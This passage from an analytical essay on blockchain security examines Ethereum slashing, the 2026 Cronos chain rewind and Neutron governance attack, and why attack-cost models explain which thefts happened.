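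Under the ruling, breaking a consensus protocol's rules isn't automatically fraud, so the legal part of the penalty S may be smaller than people had assumed. But this is one trial judge's decision on particular charges, and Clarke left open whether the brothers had committed other crimes. A double spender may also be easier to convict, because that fraud depends on persuading an exchange that it has been paid.

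### Who gets slashed

eth2book's *Slashing* (January 2026 edition) attributes every known slashing on Ethereum, except that of the proposer in the relay attack, to operators who ran the same validator keys on two machines at once, perhaps to keep going if one failed. The machines sign different votes, which the protocol can't distinguish from an attack.

Before the 2025 cut, Ethereum's developers had raised the initial penalty for a standard validator from 0.25 ether to 0.5 and then to 1, according to Rated. eth2book had argued that the penalty should be abolished because its only effect had been to punish small operators for setting up their machines badly.

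That complaint is fair for accidents, but the cut also made deliberate equivocation cheaper. A proposer who did the same thing today would pay about 0.09 ether ($160) in total penalties and lose the income from the validator, which Ethereum would expel. The relays' precautions now protect the bots far more than slashing does.

The record doesn't prove that slashing deters attacks. Operators may have stayed honest because they feared the penalty, had nothing to gain, or never thought of attacking. The only known deliberate offender expected to gain hundreds of times the whole deposit, and in theory slashing should fail to deter an attack that profitable. This case is consistent with the theory, but a single case can't establish much more.

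### Validators who rewound their own chain

In the summer of 2026, validators on Cronos, a blockchain that the exchange Crypto.com launched in 2021, rewrote confirmed history to undo a theft. On 30 August, somebody pushed the price of a thinly traded token up about a hundredfold within minutes and used the token as collateral to borrow from Tectonic, the chain's largest lending service. The loans came to $120.4 million, according to Daodu (2026) in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*.

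The validators halted the chain and restarted it from the last block before the exploit. They discarded 10,961 blocks, or an hour and 54 minutes of transactions. This recovered about $111.2 million, but the attacker had already moved $9.19 million to other blockchains. White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, gives lower figures of more than $75 million borrowed and about $6 million taken off the chain.

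This was a safety failure, because the validators reversed everybody's payments from those two hours along with the thief's. Anyone who had handed over goods or cash for coins in that time would have been in the same position as a double-spend victim, although nobody had set out to rob them.

The models describe how validators could rewrite the ledger but not why they would. In the earlier games, large operators had a reason not to join an attack because it could lower the coin's price. On Cronos, the loss would have come from letting the theft stand. White writes that the chain has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com controls many of them. An operator with that much control presumably had a lot to lose from a $100 million theft, so the holdings that should make it a trustworthy validator gave it a reason to rewrite the ledger. Doing so kept the chain offline for nearly a day and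 drew public criticism that it wasn't really decentralised.

Coordinating such a rewind on Bitcoin or Ethereum would be slower and more contentious, but it isn't impossible. Daodu argues that both chains are safe because nobody could coordinate thousands of independent miners or validators. But a single operator can run many machines, and Ethereum's community has changed its ledger before.

A second case from 2026 involved a cheap attack and a similar rescue. The developers of the Neutron blockchain had stopped active work on it in June, but applications on it still held money. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that somebody bought $20,200 worth of Neutron's governance tokens, enough to win a vote that gave the buyer control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker moved $1.8 million to Ethereum before validators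 paused Neutron and then Cosmos Hub, a connected chain. During a pause of about 24 hours, the Cosmos Hub validators moved about 1.73 million of that chain's coins from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by a group of validator companies.

The vote concerned applications, not blocks, but the calculation is the same as for buying a majority of stake. The attacker spent $20,200 and took 89 times that amount. Votes had become cheap because the chain was failing, but the money they controlled was still there. A chain's security can therefore collapse without any change in its protocol if the price of its token falls faster than the value the token protects.

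### Which cases the models predicted

| Case | Gain | Cost and penalty | Who bore the loss | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double spends on small coins | Up to millions of dollars | Computing power, largely repaid by block rewards | Mainly exchanges | Yes |
| Qubic on Monero | Publicity, perhaps | $81,000 in lost rewards, plus bonuses | Other miners | The loss, but not the campaign |
| Ethereum proposer | $20–25 million | About 1.1 ether and a prosecution | Owners of trading bots | Only once the software fault was known |
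| Cronos rewind | A theft undone | A day offline | Anyone paid in those two hours | The ability, but not the motive |
| Neutron vote | $1.8 million | $20,200 | Users of two applications | Yes |

The inequality fits the attacks well. In each theft, the gain was far larger than the cost and the penalty. The models' errors come from the players and moves they leave out. For example, a model of Monero that includes only its miners omits a sponsor, and a model of Ethereum's votes omits a relay.

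The cases also show that a modeller could easily overestimate G. The Cronos attacker kept about 8% of the money borrowed, by Daodu's figures, and the Neutron attacker took about 19% of the money within reach. Each attacker gained only what they could move to another chain before the validators intervened.

### Why nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin or Ethereum

Budish compares Bitcoin's security to a bank with many guards but no police to call and no prison for robbers. If the flow cost were the only deterrent, thefts of more than about $5 million would be profitable, and somebody should have attacked by now.

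The stock cost best explains the pattern among proof-of-work coins. Thieves double-spent coins for which they could rent mining power or borrow it from a larger chain. Monero's hash function runs well on ordinary processors, so Qubic's miners were not risking specialised machines. Bitcoin's miners would be, but their machines lose value only if an attack lowers the price, and there is little sign that attacks on other coins have done so. Monero's price hardly changed during Qubic's campaign, and Moroz and colleagues found no consistent fall after attacks on small coins. Neither case closely resembles a large theft on Bitcoin, which could frighten far more people.

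Legal risk alone can't explain this pattern, because theft from a small coin is just as illegal. It probably matters more as the sums grow, since a billion-dollar theft would attract far more investigators. In the Peraire-Bueno case, prosecutors charged the brothers 13 months after the attack, even though, according to Flashbots, the money behind the validator had come through Aztec, a service that hides the origin of payments. The brothers were acquitted, but only after two and a half years under indictment. A large mining company or staking firm would want to avoid such a prosecution even if it expected to win.

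Another explanation is that a thief couldn't spend the proceeds. What happened on Cronos and Neutron supports this, but only for chains whose validators can halt the chain within hours. Nobody can halt Bitcoin that way. A thief on Bitcoin would depend on exchanges paying out a very large sum before anyone noticed the reversal, and exchanges can delay large withdrawals.

Some operators may also simply be honest. eth2book says that volunteers quickly find evidence of equivocation on Ethereum, although the protocol pays no separate reward for it because a proposer could copy the report and claim the money. Monero's users monitored Qubic although the protocol paid them nothing for it. Any proposer using an affected relay could also have exploited the fault in the relay software, but only one is known to have done so. The others may have been honest, but it seems at least as likely that they hadn't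 noticed the fault.

These explanations are hard to separate because a company protecting its machines, its licence and its reputation behaves like an honest node as long as the stakes are moderate. The difference would show if the possible gain grew, because an honest operator would still refuse to attack, while one with $2 billion of machines to lose might accept $5 billion. For Bitcoin, the main deterrents seem to be the stock cost and the shortage of rentable mining power. For Ethereum, where validators can be slashed but a large enough coalition can block the penalty, the exposure of well-known operators to lawsuits and lost business probably matters more than it does in the models.

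### What the record leaves out

The cases above are not a random sample, because Qubic advertised its campaign and the thefts from Tectonic and Neutron were too large to hide. An attacker who tries a double spend and fails may leave only an abandoned branch, which most nodes never see. The Monero study monitored the chain from several nodes, but 93 of Qubic's abandoned blocks appeared only in data that users had collected from inside Qubic's network. An exchange that loses money also has a reason to keep quiet about it.

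Ethereum's slashing record doesn't have this problem, because every slashing is on the chain. But it covers only offences that leave two conflicting signatures, so validators who censor a payment, withhold a vote or turn down a bribe don't appear in it.

Successful attacks show that attacking can pay, but not how often it pays, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. An estimate of the average return based only on the thefts would therefore be too high. Someone who studied only the largest chains would see no successful attacks and might conclude that the danger is negligible.

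A simple calculation shows that the second inference is weak. If attacks arrived at random at a constant rate, T years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 3/T per year. Bitcoin has run for almost 18 years, which rules out more than one successful attack every six years on average. Ethereum has used proof of stake for a little over four years, which rules out only a rate above one every 17 months. Even these limits assume that the incentive to attack has stayed the same, although the sums on both chains and the markets for betting against them have changed enormously.
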